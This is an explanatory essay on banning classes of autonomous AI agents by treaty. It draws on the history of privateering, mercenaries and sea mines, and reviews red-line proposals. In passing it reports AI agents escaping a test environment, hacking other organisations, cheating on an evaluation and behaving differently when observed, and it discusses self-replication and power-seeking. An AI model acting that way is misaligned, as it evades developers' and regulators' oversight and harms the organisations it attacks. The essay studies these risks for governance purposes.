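# Banning classes of autonomous AI agents by treaty

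## What a treaty ban on a class of AI agents would be

A treaty ban on a class of AI agents would be an agreement between states not to build, run or permit any autonomous software in a defined category. States have made similar agreements about weapons, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which prohibits its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to pass laws that hold everyone on their territory to the same rule. Whether a treaty could do the same for AI agents depends a good deal on identifying who is responsible for an agent's actions, which is often harder than identifying who owns a chemical plant.

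### AI agents and their principals

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions without a person approving each one. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that runs in a loop. A person supplies a goal, such as booking a trip, and the program passes it to the model. The model's output names an action, such as a web search or a payment, and the program carries out the action and feeds the result back. The loop repeats until the model's output ends it. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's program has usually carried out a bad action before anyone looks.

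Agents vary widely in how much of the loop the model controls. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels. At the first, the program prints the model's output and nothing else depends on it. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next, but people still fix the set of tools. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and the scale treats the system, rather than any person, as in control. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop agents of the fifth level, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. This is close to proposing a class ban, though they present it as an ethical argument rather than a draft treaty.

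Other writers define the term differently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus definition and instead described what makes a system more agentic: more complex goals, more complex environments, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action in the world. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition that includes drones and robots, groups of agents that act together, and any agent that another agent creates, including a copy of itself. A treaty that covered one running program but not its copies would be easy to evade.

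A running AI agent is a process on physical computers, and the host state is the state where those computers are located. The developer or the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) may be based in a different state, and any harm may also occur in a different state.

An agent's principal is the person, organisation or state that it acts for and that can instruct or stop it. A traveller who asks an agent to book flights is its principal. Delegated actors, meaning anyone or anything that acts for a principal with discretion of its own, existed long before software. Mercenaries are one example, and so were privateers, private captains with a government licence to seize enemy merchant ships. Most of the trouble in this subject arises when an agent acts for someone who cannot instruct or stop it, or when outsiders cannot tell who its principal is.

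Technical standards do not settle the matter. Agents increasingly connect to tools and to each other through common protocols, which let a system confirm that an agent exists and has permission to enter. Blycha and colleagues point out that these protocols do not establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether anyone validly granted the authority under which it acted. They propose a registry to close this "legal attribution gap", so they have some reason to define the gap broadly. Their narrower point about the protocols still seems right, to the extent that a login identifies only an account and not the person or organization the agent acts for.

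### How a class ban differs from other rules

A class ban is a treaty rule that prohibits every member of a defined category. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is an example. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was only a rule on use, because it prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. The New START treaty of 2010 set a limit on numbers, allowing the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

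Suppose states are worried about agents that can copy themselves onto computers their operators do not control. Under a class ban, no party could build or run such an agent, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, even for a harmless purpose. A limit on numbers might allow each party to run a thousand, but this is an awkward rule because software is so easy to copy. A rule on use would let states keep the agents but forbid releasing them into, for instance, another state's power grid. The class ban prohibits harmless agents in the category along with dangerous ones, but nobody has to establish what a particular agent was for.

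One treaty can combine a class ban with rules on use. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants states to ban autonomous weapon systems that target people and to restrict the rest so that they behave predictably, as The News International reported in *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some of these systems are AI agents, but the proposal would not cover the many AI agents that are not weapons.

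A rule on use can also exist without a treaty. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and a looser account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". From the public accounts, this appears to be a spoken understanding about one kind of decision, and it leaves both countries free to build any kind of agent.

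Non-binding declarations commit leaders politically but not legally. One example is the September 2026 statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 signatories hold that AI must remain under human direction, and they invite UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. They also ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but the statement does not legally require it. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that the statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

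Domestic law, by contrast, has courts and penalties, but its reach is mostly local. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The allegations have not yet been proved. If California wins, the judgment will affect OpenAI but do little about a developer on another continent who builds the same thing. A treaty is meant to close that gap by getting many states to adopt the same prohibition at once.

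### What a treaty can reach

A treaty binds the states that join it. As a rule it places no duty directly on companies or residents, and it cannot bind software at all. A ban on a class of agents would therefore work through a chain of people:

1. Governments sign and ratify the treaty until enough have done so for it to enter into force, the moment it starts to bind its parties.
2. Each party writes the prohibition into its own law, normally with penalties.
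3. Its regulators, police and courts apply that law to developers, to operators and to the firms that rent out computers.
4. One of those people declines to build the agent, alters it or switches it off.

The prohibition affects the agent only at the last step, and only if someone there has the practical power to act. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said in WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026), "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." She was talking about weapons, where the law already has an answer of sorts in that the commander remains responsible for the use of force. A treaty on AI agents would need someone in the commander's role, and for some agents there is no obvious candidate.

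International law already applies to agents. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argued in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that existing rules prohibit states from using agents to cause physical harm abroad or to interfere coercively in other states' affairs. It also argued that states arguably owe due diligence over the agents that companies develop and deploy in their territory or jurisdiction. This is a duty to take reasonable steps to stop that territory or jurisdiction being used to harm others. Companies follow international human rights guidance voluntarily. The Partnership on AI urges governments not to overlook these tools while they discuss new agreements.

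That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a new treaty. A class ban would mainly change when a state is in breach. Just Security acknowledges that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, while agents may act in unforeseen ways, so an injured state could struggle to show that another state failed in its duty of care. Under a class ban, the injured state would not need to show this, because a party would be in breach once it built or permitted a prohibited agent, even if the agent had hurt no one. The ban would also replace a duty that "arguably" exists with a text the parties had accepted. It would not by itself improve enforcement, because no central body compels states to obey international law, and the UN Security Council, which has the power to act, often deadlocks.

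### Agents with no clear state principal

An agent has no state principal if nobody can show that a state ordered, controlled or adopted its acts. Most commercial agents fit this description and are not a problem for a treaty. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, has the shop as its principal, and a treaty can reach the agent through the law of the state where the shop is located. Problems arise when the agent also has no private principal, when that principal has lost control of it, or when a state uses the lack of proof to avoid responsibility. This can happen in four ways.

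In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the OpenAI case and found that the agents had pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on the evaluation, according to passages quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The developer in such a case is easy to name once the facts are out, but neither it nor any state ordered the attack.

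An operator can abandon an agent or lose control of it. A small firm might abandon its trading agent by going bankrupt while the agent is still running on servers paid for until the spring. Somebody could probably still stop that agent, but nobody is trying. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

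Someone can launch an agent to act on its own behalf from the start. For example, a hobbyist might give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, tell it to earn enough to rent its own computers, and then delete every password that would let them back in. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, write that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, such an agent could become much harder to find.

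A state can use an AI agent and deny doing so. An intelligence service could run one from rented servers in a third country, have it break into a neighbour's foreign ministry, and blame criminals.

An ownerless agent has no state principal, and no private person or organisation directs it. The bankrupt firm's agent and the hobbyist's are ownerless. An escaped agent is arguably ownerless while it is outside its developer's control, though the developer may recover it. The intelligence service's agent looks ownerless but has a principal who could stop it with one instruction.

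These cases can look identical to the victim. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A government that did send an agent on purpose could also plausibly claim that it had escaped from a test, since other agents have done so.

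### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force in December 2026 appears to ban any class of AI agents. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a ban on armed agents would most naturally belong, has no protocol on autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that talks in Geneva in November ended with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years, but no commitment to binding rules. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations had called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that is about to pass. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті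 АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (in Ukrainian). Washington and Beijing did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the November summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. The question is now a practical one, however. After the year's incidents, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the governance problem is moving from AI models to AI agents, and that a local failure could spread across national borders.

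For states to agree on a class ban and keep it, five conditions would have to hold:

- The class is definable, so that a developer or an inspector can tell whether a given agent falls inside it.
- States share an interest in the ban, including the states whose companies build the most capable agents.
- The ban is verifiable, meaning that parties have some means of checking that the others are keeping it.
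- Someone answers for the agent, even when no state sent it and no private person directs it.
- A forum exists that is able to decide, with the necessary states in the room and a procedure that lets them reach a result.

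## How states banned privateers and tried to ban mercenaries

States have tried at least twice to outlaw a whole category of people who fought on delegated authority. They abolished privateering in 1856, and no major naval power has commissioned a privateer since. They began trying to outlaw mercenaries in 1977, but mercenaries still operate. Privateers and mercenaries resemble AI agents more closely than chemical weapons do, because they too act on delegated authority.

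### How a letter of marque tied a captain to a state

The word "privateer" meant both a privately owned ship and its licensed captain. Florian Egloff's *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (2015) dates the first English licences to 1243, when Henry III offered them in return for half the profits. The government usually paid for little except the licence itself. Robert DeWitte's *Let Privateers Marque Terrorism* (2007), a law student's case for reviving the practice, uses this private funding to distinguish privateers from modern defence contractors, whom the state both pays and regulates.

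By the time of the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, a voyage went roughly like this:

1. The shipowner applied for a letter of marque, a government document that authorised a particular ship to capture enemy vessels.
2. The owner posted a bond, which he stood to lose if the crew broke the terms of the letter or mistreated prisoners. The American law of 1812 set it at $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men.
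3. The captain brought a captured ship, known as a prize, into a friendly port. A prize court examined the ship's papers and heard from its owners. If the capture was lawful, the court transferred ownership to the captor. If it was not, the court ordered him to give the ship back and could make him pay damages.
4. The owners and crew sold the prize and divided the money, sometimes after the government had taken a share. Egloff notes that Queen Anne let English privateers keep everything, to attract more of them.

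Governments also issued letters in peacetime. An English merchant robbed by a French ship could get one that allowed him to attack French ships until he recovered the value of his loss. This was the "reprisal" in the American phrase "letters of marque and reprisal".

The arrangement gave a captain good reasons to stay under his government's authority. Without a letter of marque, he was legally a pirate, and he needed a prize court's judgment to sell captured ships and cargo with clear title. The state did not need to watch him at sea as long as it controlled the license and the sale.

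In between, the state had very little control. DeWitte describes crews working unsupervised by any superior authority, and a bond that did little to deter abuses. In 1758 Britain encouraged its privateers to attack neutral ships carrying French colonial goods, and so many did so that the insurer Lloyd's complained. According to Egloff, the government responded by setting a minimum vessel size to keep out the smallest operators. The problem was worst at the end of a war, when navies absorbed some privateers and others turned to piracy. In Egloff's account, Sir Walter Raleigh kept looting after James I made peace with Spain, and the king had him executed.

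Governments tolerated this because privateers were cheap and did a lot of damage. DeWitte cites an admission in the House of Lords that Britain had lost 559 ships to American raiders by February 1778.

### The bargain of 1856

In 1785 the United States and Prussia agreed that, if they ever went to war, neither would commission privateers against the other's merchant ships. This was the first such ban on record between the United States and a European power. The naval historian Michael Crawford traces the clause to Benjamin Franklin, who had commissioned three privateers. Franklin thought that the prospect of booty encouraged wars and that privateersmen became robbers when peace came. American diplomats offered the same terms to Britain and other trading partners, but only Prussia accepted. It probably helped that the two countries were unlikely to fight each other at sea.

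A general ban on privateering came out of the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, in which Britain and France were allies and had to agree on how to treat neutral ships. Britain had long claimed a right to seize enemy goods, even aboard neutral ships. France wanted a neutral flag to protect the cargo because it had depended on neutral ships to carry its colonial trade in earlier wars against Britain. For the length of the war, both countries followed the French rule, known as "free ships, free goods". In 1854 the United States began pressing European governments to make the rule permanent.

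Egloff argues that Britain knew it could hardly return to its old practice after the war, so it offered to give it up in exchange for the abolition of privateering. Britain had an enormous merchant fleet that privateers could attack, and the United States had a large one that it could arm at short notice. An American alliance with France would have been dangerous even for the Royal Navy. Some British liberals also found privateering barbaric.

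Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the Paris Declaration on 16 April 1856. Its first rule is that privateering "is, and remains, abolished". The other three rules deal with trade. Enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships are safe from capture, except for contraband such as weapons. A blockade binds neutrals only if the blockading navy can close the coast.

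The signatories agreed to invite every absent state to join, and about forty had joined by 1858. A state that joined had to accept all four rules, which applied only between parties. Small trading countries with no privateers benefited, because they gained protection for their cargoes in return for giving up privateering, which they were not using.

The deal was awkward for the United States, which had asked for the trade rules. William Marcy, the Secretary of State, replied that his country would give up privateers only if the parties also exempted private property at sea from capture by navies. Otherwise, he argued, the ban would disarm countries with small navies and let large navies keep seizing merchant ships. In a passage that DeWitte quotes, Marcy described large standing forces as a burden on the people and a danger to civil liberty, so the United States did not intend to build a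 big navy to make up the difference. He also answered the moral case against privateers, arguing that if greed discredited them, it ought to discredit naval crews too, since they also received prize money.

Crawford shows that the United States was serious about the exemption. American governments had wanted it since the 1780s, arguing that armies on land were already supposed to leave private property alone. Britain would not accept it because seizing merchant ships was one of its navy's main weapons. Spain also stayed out until 1908, and Mexico until 1909.

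### Whether the ban held, and why

The American Civil War tested the Declaration five years after its signing, although neither side was a party. The Confederacy issued letters of marque, but Lincoln's government did not. In 1861 the Union offered to join the Declaration after all, evidently hoping that the European parties would then have to treat Confederate privateers as outlaws. Britain wanted an exception for the war already under way, and the talks collapsed. The Union also tried captured crews for piracy, but stopped after the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, threatened to retaliate against Union prisoners.

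Confederate privateers suffered most from having nowhere to sell the ships they captured. Britain and other neutral powers closed their ports to prizes from either side, and the Union blockade made it hard to bring them home, so captains struggled to reach a prize court or a buyer. Within a couple of years most owners had given up or turned to blockade running, and the Confederacy was raiding commerce with commissioned warships such as the *Alabama*.

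Later disputes were about what counted as privateering. In 1870 Prussia invited shipowners to lend vessels and crews to a volunteer navy, which France called privateering under another name, but the scheme came to nothing. Spain and the United States had not joined the Declaration when they went to war in 1898, but neither issued letters of marque. The Hague conference of 1907 clarified that a converted merchant ship would count as a warship only if a commissioned officer commanded it and its crew was under naval discipline.

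The United States refused to join that agreement as well, again because of private property. Crawford dates the end of this policy to 7 December 1941, the day of Pearl Harbor, when American policymakers abandoned the principle that merchant ships should be immune. The United States had been the most important holdout, and it implicitly accepted the end of privateering in 1961, 105 years after the Declaration of Paris, when it ratified a convention on the high seas that contained the 1907 definition of a warship.

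One explanation for this success is that privateering was already in decline. Egloff describes a long shift from privateers to professional navies, and DeWitte adds that the US Navy came to resent losing good recruits to privateers' profits. This explains Britain's interest in a ban and American resistance to one well, but it doesn't explain why about forty states joined quickly, most of which had no great navy to rely on.

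Technology is another possible explanation for the ban. Steam engines and armour made it harder for a converted merchant ship to outrun or outfight a warship, and a steamer needed coal from friendly ports. But Confederate shipowners still thought privateering worth trying in 1861, so it cannot have been obsolete in 1856.

So many states seem to have signed mainly because they gained protection for their trade in exchange for abolishing privateering. Navies and steam probably explain why hardly any wanted to go back on it later. If that is right, a ban on AI agents would start from a worse position, because states would be giving up a technology that is becoming more useful to them every year. The 1856 ban removed doubt about which government was responsible for raids on commerce, because states now carried them out with their own navies. The raiding itself continued, most destructively with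 submarines.

### Mercenaries and a definition built on motive

A mercenary fights for pay in someone else's war. In the 1960s and 1970s, hired Europeans fought in Congo, Nigeria and Angola, and newly independent African states pushed for a ban. The main result was Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It denies mercenaries the right to combatant or prisoner-of-war status, so whoever captures them may prosecute them simply for having fought, but it does not prohibit being a mercenary.

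The article also applies to very few people, because a person has to meet all six of its tests at once.

| Test in Article 47 | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict | Foreigners on long-term service in a regular army |
| He takes a direct part in the hostilities | Trainers, planners and technicians |
| His motive is essentially private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank earn | Anyone who can claim to believe in the cause, and anyone on ordinary army pay |
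| He is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls | Russian employees of the Wagner company who fought in Ukraine |
| He does not belong to the armed forces of a party | Anyone whom the hiring government enrols in its own forces |
| No outside state sent him on official duty as one of its soldiers | Military advisers on loan from an ally |

Some of these gaps are deliberate and sensible, since few governments wanted to outlaw the Nepalese Gurkhas in the British army. The motive test causes the most trouble. A prosecutor would have to prove why a fighter signed up, and many fighters want both the money and the cause. In 1976, before Article 47 existed, a British inquiry under Lord Diplock warned that any definition requiring proof of motive would be unworkable. The historian Geoffrey Best later mocked the Article 47 definition for being so easy to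 escape.

The UN General Assembly went further in 1989, when it adopted the International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries. The convention makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and forbids states to do so themselves. It also adds a second definition for people hired to overthrow a government, so it covers coups as well as wars. Both definitions still require a motive of private gain. The convention needed only 22 ratifications to enter into force, but didn't get them until 2001. In the early 2020s it had 37 parties, which were fewer than a fifth of the UN's members and included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council. One or two more states may have joined since.

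In *Mercenaries* (2007), the international relations scholar Sarah Percy argued that states have long had a strong norm against mercenaries, based on the belief that people should not kill for money without a proper cause and outside legitimate control. In her account, the norm's strength helped make the law weak, because the drafters tried to write the moral objection itself into the treaty, and that objection was about motive. They were also reluctant to make states responsible for stopping private citizens from going abroad to fight.

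Percy's argument explains the odd wording better than cynical drafting would. It is less convincing on why only 37 states became parties, because several of the others have large private military industries or rely on them, and so had an interest in staying out. Nobody offered those states anything like the protection for neutral trade that had brought states into the Paris Declaration.

Privateers were also easier to identify than mercenaries. A court could identify a privateer by his letter of marque, whatever he thought about the war, but the definition of a mercenary depends partly on motive, which no such document records. Banning AI agents built for a harmful purpose would be a similar mistake, since a developer could describe almost any agent as a research project or a backup tool.

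### Hackers as privateers

Egloff compares privateers to a more recent kind of delegated actor, hackers with ties to states. He argues against using Cold War ideas such as deterrence in cybersecurity, because they assume that states face other states. In practice, governments also deal with criminals, companies and hackers who have some connection to a state. He sorts actors at sea and online into state, semi-state and criminal groups, and counts privateers as semi-state. He claims that hackers resemble the actors of sea warfare in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, that governments are building cyber forces much as they once built navies to replace privateers, and that the harm semi-state actors cause may eventually push states towards a ban, as it did in 1856.

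A government that lets its hackers keep what they find is paying them much as Queen Anne paid her privateers. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's security service and two hackers over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. They alleged that one of the hackers also searched the accounts for credit card and gift card numbers for his own profit.

The comparison is weaker on government authorisation. A privateer wanted to show his letter of marque, because it was his defence against a charge of piracy. A hacker who works for a state normally hides the connection, and so does the state. He is more like a pirate whom a government quietly tolerates. This secrecy also removes the easiest part of the 1856 solution, in which a government kept its promise by no longer issuing a public document.

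Egloff's comparison with navies also looks weaker now. Many states have military cyber forces, but these have not replaced private hackers, and the United States has recently begun to invite private companies to take part. An eventual ban would require a modern equivalent of neutral trade, a benefit that states could obtain only by giving up their hackers, and no obvious candidate has appeared.

### Letters of marque in 2025 and 2026

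The US Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque and reprisal. Three recent bills would use that power, but none appears to have become law.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the earliest of these bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025). His office's press release, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), uses a different title. The bill would allow the president to commission private persons to seize the people and property of cybercriminal enterprises outside the United States. Its definition of a criminal enterprise "includes a foreign government", so on its face it would let a president license a private raid on a state. In December 2025 Senator Mike Lee introduced the U.S. Senate's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025),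 which has nearly the same wording but targets drug cartels. It had not advanced by July 2026, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*.

Lee's second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, is the most detailed. The president would name foreign individuals or entities responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, list them in a public registry, and commission private hackers to disrupt their systems and seize their assets. Each hacker would post a bond and keep a log of operations for at least five years. The president could claim up to 15 per cent of the recovered assets for the government to fund further bounties. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026) describes this as "splitting the profits with the federal government".

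The bills include the letter, the bond and the share of the prize, but none of the three provides for a prize court. Lee's cyber bill also bars lawsuits over any act that the letter expressly authorises. If a hacker emptied the wrong company's cryptocurrency wallet, the company, unlike a shipowner in 1812, would have no court set up to hear its claim.

This gap matters more online than it did at sea, because mistakes are more likely. Devin Lynch, a former US cyber policy official writing for Aspen Digital, points out that malware, unlike a ship, has no flag to identify it, and that investigators can often say only who was probably behind an attack. He also expects other states to license their own hackers if Washington does. He thinks there are few prizes to seize, although ransomware gangs hold a good deal of cryptocurrency.

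The Trump administration has taken a more cautious route. On 12 August 2026 the president signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), creating a programme for vetted American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025, according to the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). No earlier administration had publicly endorsed letting companies do this, according to Dustin Volz in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals*.

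The companies would have far less freedom than a privateer did. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that goes beyond the approved operation must stop and report it. Volz describes $1 million fines for violations, but under the memorandum the departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract.

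Some press coverage called the companies "cyber privateers". Justin Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, objects that the memorandum never mentions letters of marque or prizes. It relies on an exception for law enforcement in the main US anti-hacking statute, and no court has ruled on whether that exception covers private firms. It also offers companies no obvious way to make money, so Hardy doubts the best ones will join. The firms would also fail DeWitte's test for privateers, because they would work under contract and government direction. Emily Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, thinks much depends on how the government implements the programme and whether the terms suit companies' appetite for risk.

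For a treaty on AI agents, the most interesting part of the memorandum is its presumption that a foreign group behind an attack is neither part of a foreign government nor working wholly under one's direction. The group is a permissible target unless officials have clear intelligence to the contrary. A gang that works for a ministry on some days and for itself on others would therefore remain a target. The ministry might, with some reason, see an attack on that gang as an attack by the United States, since the company would be acting on the US government's written instructions. The public text does not mention AI agents, so it leaves open whether a company could use one to carry out an approved operation.

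### What carries over to AI agents

The privateering ban was unusually easy to keep. A government complied by not issuing letters of marque, and other governments could see whether it had issued any because captains had to show them in port. Parties to the mercenary convention have to do much more, since they must find out what private people are doing, often abroad, and prosecute them for it. A ban on a class of AI agents would be closer to the mercenary convention in this respect, because most developers are private and an agent can run without a government-issued document.

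The two cases also suggest that a ban can survive without an important state if that state does not actively undermine it. The United States stayed outside the Paris Declaration for a century but commissioned no privateers in that time. Countries that hire private forces, by contrast, have stayed outside the mercenary convention and kept hiring them. A treaty on AI agents that the United States and China declined to join could survive or fail, depending on whether their companies kept building the prohibited agents.

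The biggest difference between privateers and AI agents is what they need from a state. A privateer wanted a commission because without one he risked hanging and could not lawfully sell what he took. By refusing commissions, governments removed both his legal protection and his income. An AI agent may not need a commission, since it can take payment in cryptocurrency without any court's approval. The threat of losing a bond or going to prison also cannot deter an ownerless agent, because nobody would lose the money or serve the sentence.

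An agent still has to run on somebody's computers, much as a privateer had to put into somebody's port. During the Civil War, neutral powers could not control who received Confederate letters of marque, but they could close their harbours to prizes, and doing so did much to make the letters worthless. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be to require host states to stop prohibited agents from using computers on their territory, whoever launched them.

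## Defining the class of agents to be banned

The mercenary treaties failed partly because they required proof of why a man had signed up to fight. A ban on AI agents has to rest on something easier to prove. Existing proposals define the banned class by an agent's capabilities, its behavior, its use, whether a person controls it, or whether anyone is responsible for it. Many combine these tests, sometimes in the same list. An older treaty applied a simpler test to a machine that also kept working after its crew had left.

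### The one-hour rule for sea mines

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many of the mines drifted away. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had sunk its fishing boats and coastal traders and killed five or six hundred people. The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, whose first article forbids laying an unanchored automatic contact mine unless it becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.

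This test is easy to apply. An inspector can put a mine in the water, wait an hour and set off the trigger. He doesn't need to know the crew's orders or intended target. A live mine on a beach is good evidence that somebody broke the rule, although the inspector would still have to work out whose it was. The rule also let navies keep the mines they could control. Britain had wanted to forbid unanchored mines altogether, and the one-hour limit seems to have been a concession to navies that wanted to drop such mines in front of a pursuing fleet.

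The convention achieved little in war. It applied only if every state in the war was a party, and Russia was not, so strictly speaking it bound nobody for most of the First World War. It also let states keep using older mines until they could convert them, with no fixed deadline. A German ship laid mines off the Suffolk coast on the first full day of the war with Britain, and thousands of mines later washed up in the neutral Netherlands. Another article prohibited mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a commander could avoid the ban by claiming that he also hoped to hit a warship. The convention covered only contact mines, and in 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines, which explode without being touched.

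These evasions exploited the test of purpose, the reference to one kind of trigger and the terms on which the treaty applied. None depended on a dispute about whether an hour had passed. For AI agents, this suggests defining the banned class by a property that an inspector can test, without naming a particular technology.

### Lists of red lines

Scientists and campaigners have already published lists of things that AI systems should never do, usually called red lines. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 that produced one of the first, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

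- No AI system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses.
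- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The statement would also make access to world markets depend on a country's rules meeting the common standard.

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. The experts and organisations who signed it wanted red lines by the end of 2026. The call doesn't list any, but its backers published examples and left the exact definitions to later talks. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes three that concern agents. The first would bar AI systems from replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The second would ban the release of uncontrolled cyber agents that could disrupt infrastructure. The third, a "termination principle", would require that people be able to shut a system down immediately if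 they lose control of it.

These lists are political statements, and it would be unfair to judge them as treaty drafts. The Beijing statement prohibits AI systems from being able to copy themselves, but it prohibits only the act of gaining power. A treaty drafter who borrowed from the lists would have to notice this difference, because proving an ability takes different evidence from proving an action.

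### What an agent can do

Regulators can enforce a rule based on capability before any harm occurs. For example, they could put an agent in a closed network of test computers and see whether it manages to copy itself. Mitchell and colleagues also use capability to define the systems they oppose, which are those "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They would accept semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

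The rule is too broad, however. A model that can write software and operate a computer can often copy files to another machine, so the Beijing line, read literally, might cover a large share of ordinary coding assistants. The scale that Mitchell and colleagues use has the same problem, because its top level includes any system in which the model creates and runs new code. Their phrase about predefined constraints would exclude an assistant confined to an isolated test environment, but the developer chooses the constraints, and a developer who set none could argue that the agent had not exceeded any.

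Capability also depends on the tools around the model. The same model may be harmless when it runs a shop's help page but able to copy itself once someone gives it command-line access, so drafters need to specify whether a rule applies to the model or to the agent as installed, including its tools.

Tests can also miss a dangerous agent. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants noted that some advanced models had behaved differently when observed. They also expected any limit on self-improvement to look arbitrary, because developers already use AI systems to build better ones.

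### What an agent does

A rule on behaviour prohibits particular actions, whether or not anyone asked for them. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council argue for such rules, including bans on self-replication and breaking into computer systems. They think a good red line is clear, applies everywhere and prohibits something obviously unacceptable. They acknowledge that a line against advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to make clear, because whether advice is useful depends on what the user already knows.

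Self-replication is a clearer criterion than power-seeking. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, recommends fixing one case that is definitely acceptable and one that definitely isn't, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them. The article notes that this is difficult for power-seeking, because an agent may acquire more computing power simply to finish its assigned task. Copying, however, leaves traces. If investigators find a working copy of an agent on a server whose owner never agreed to it, they have evidence of a violation almost as direct as a live mine found on a beach.

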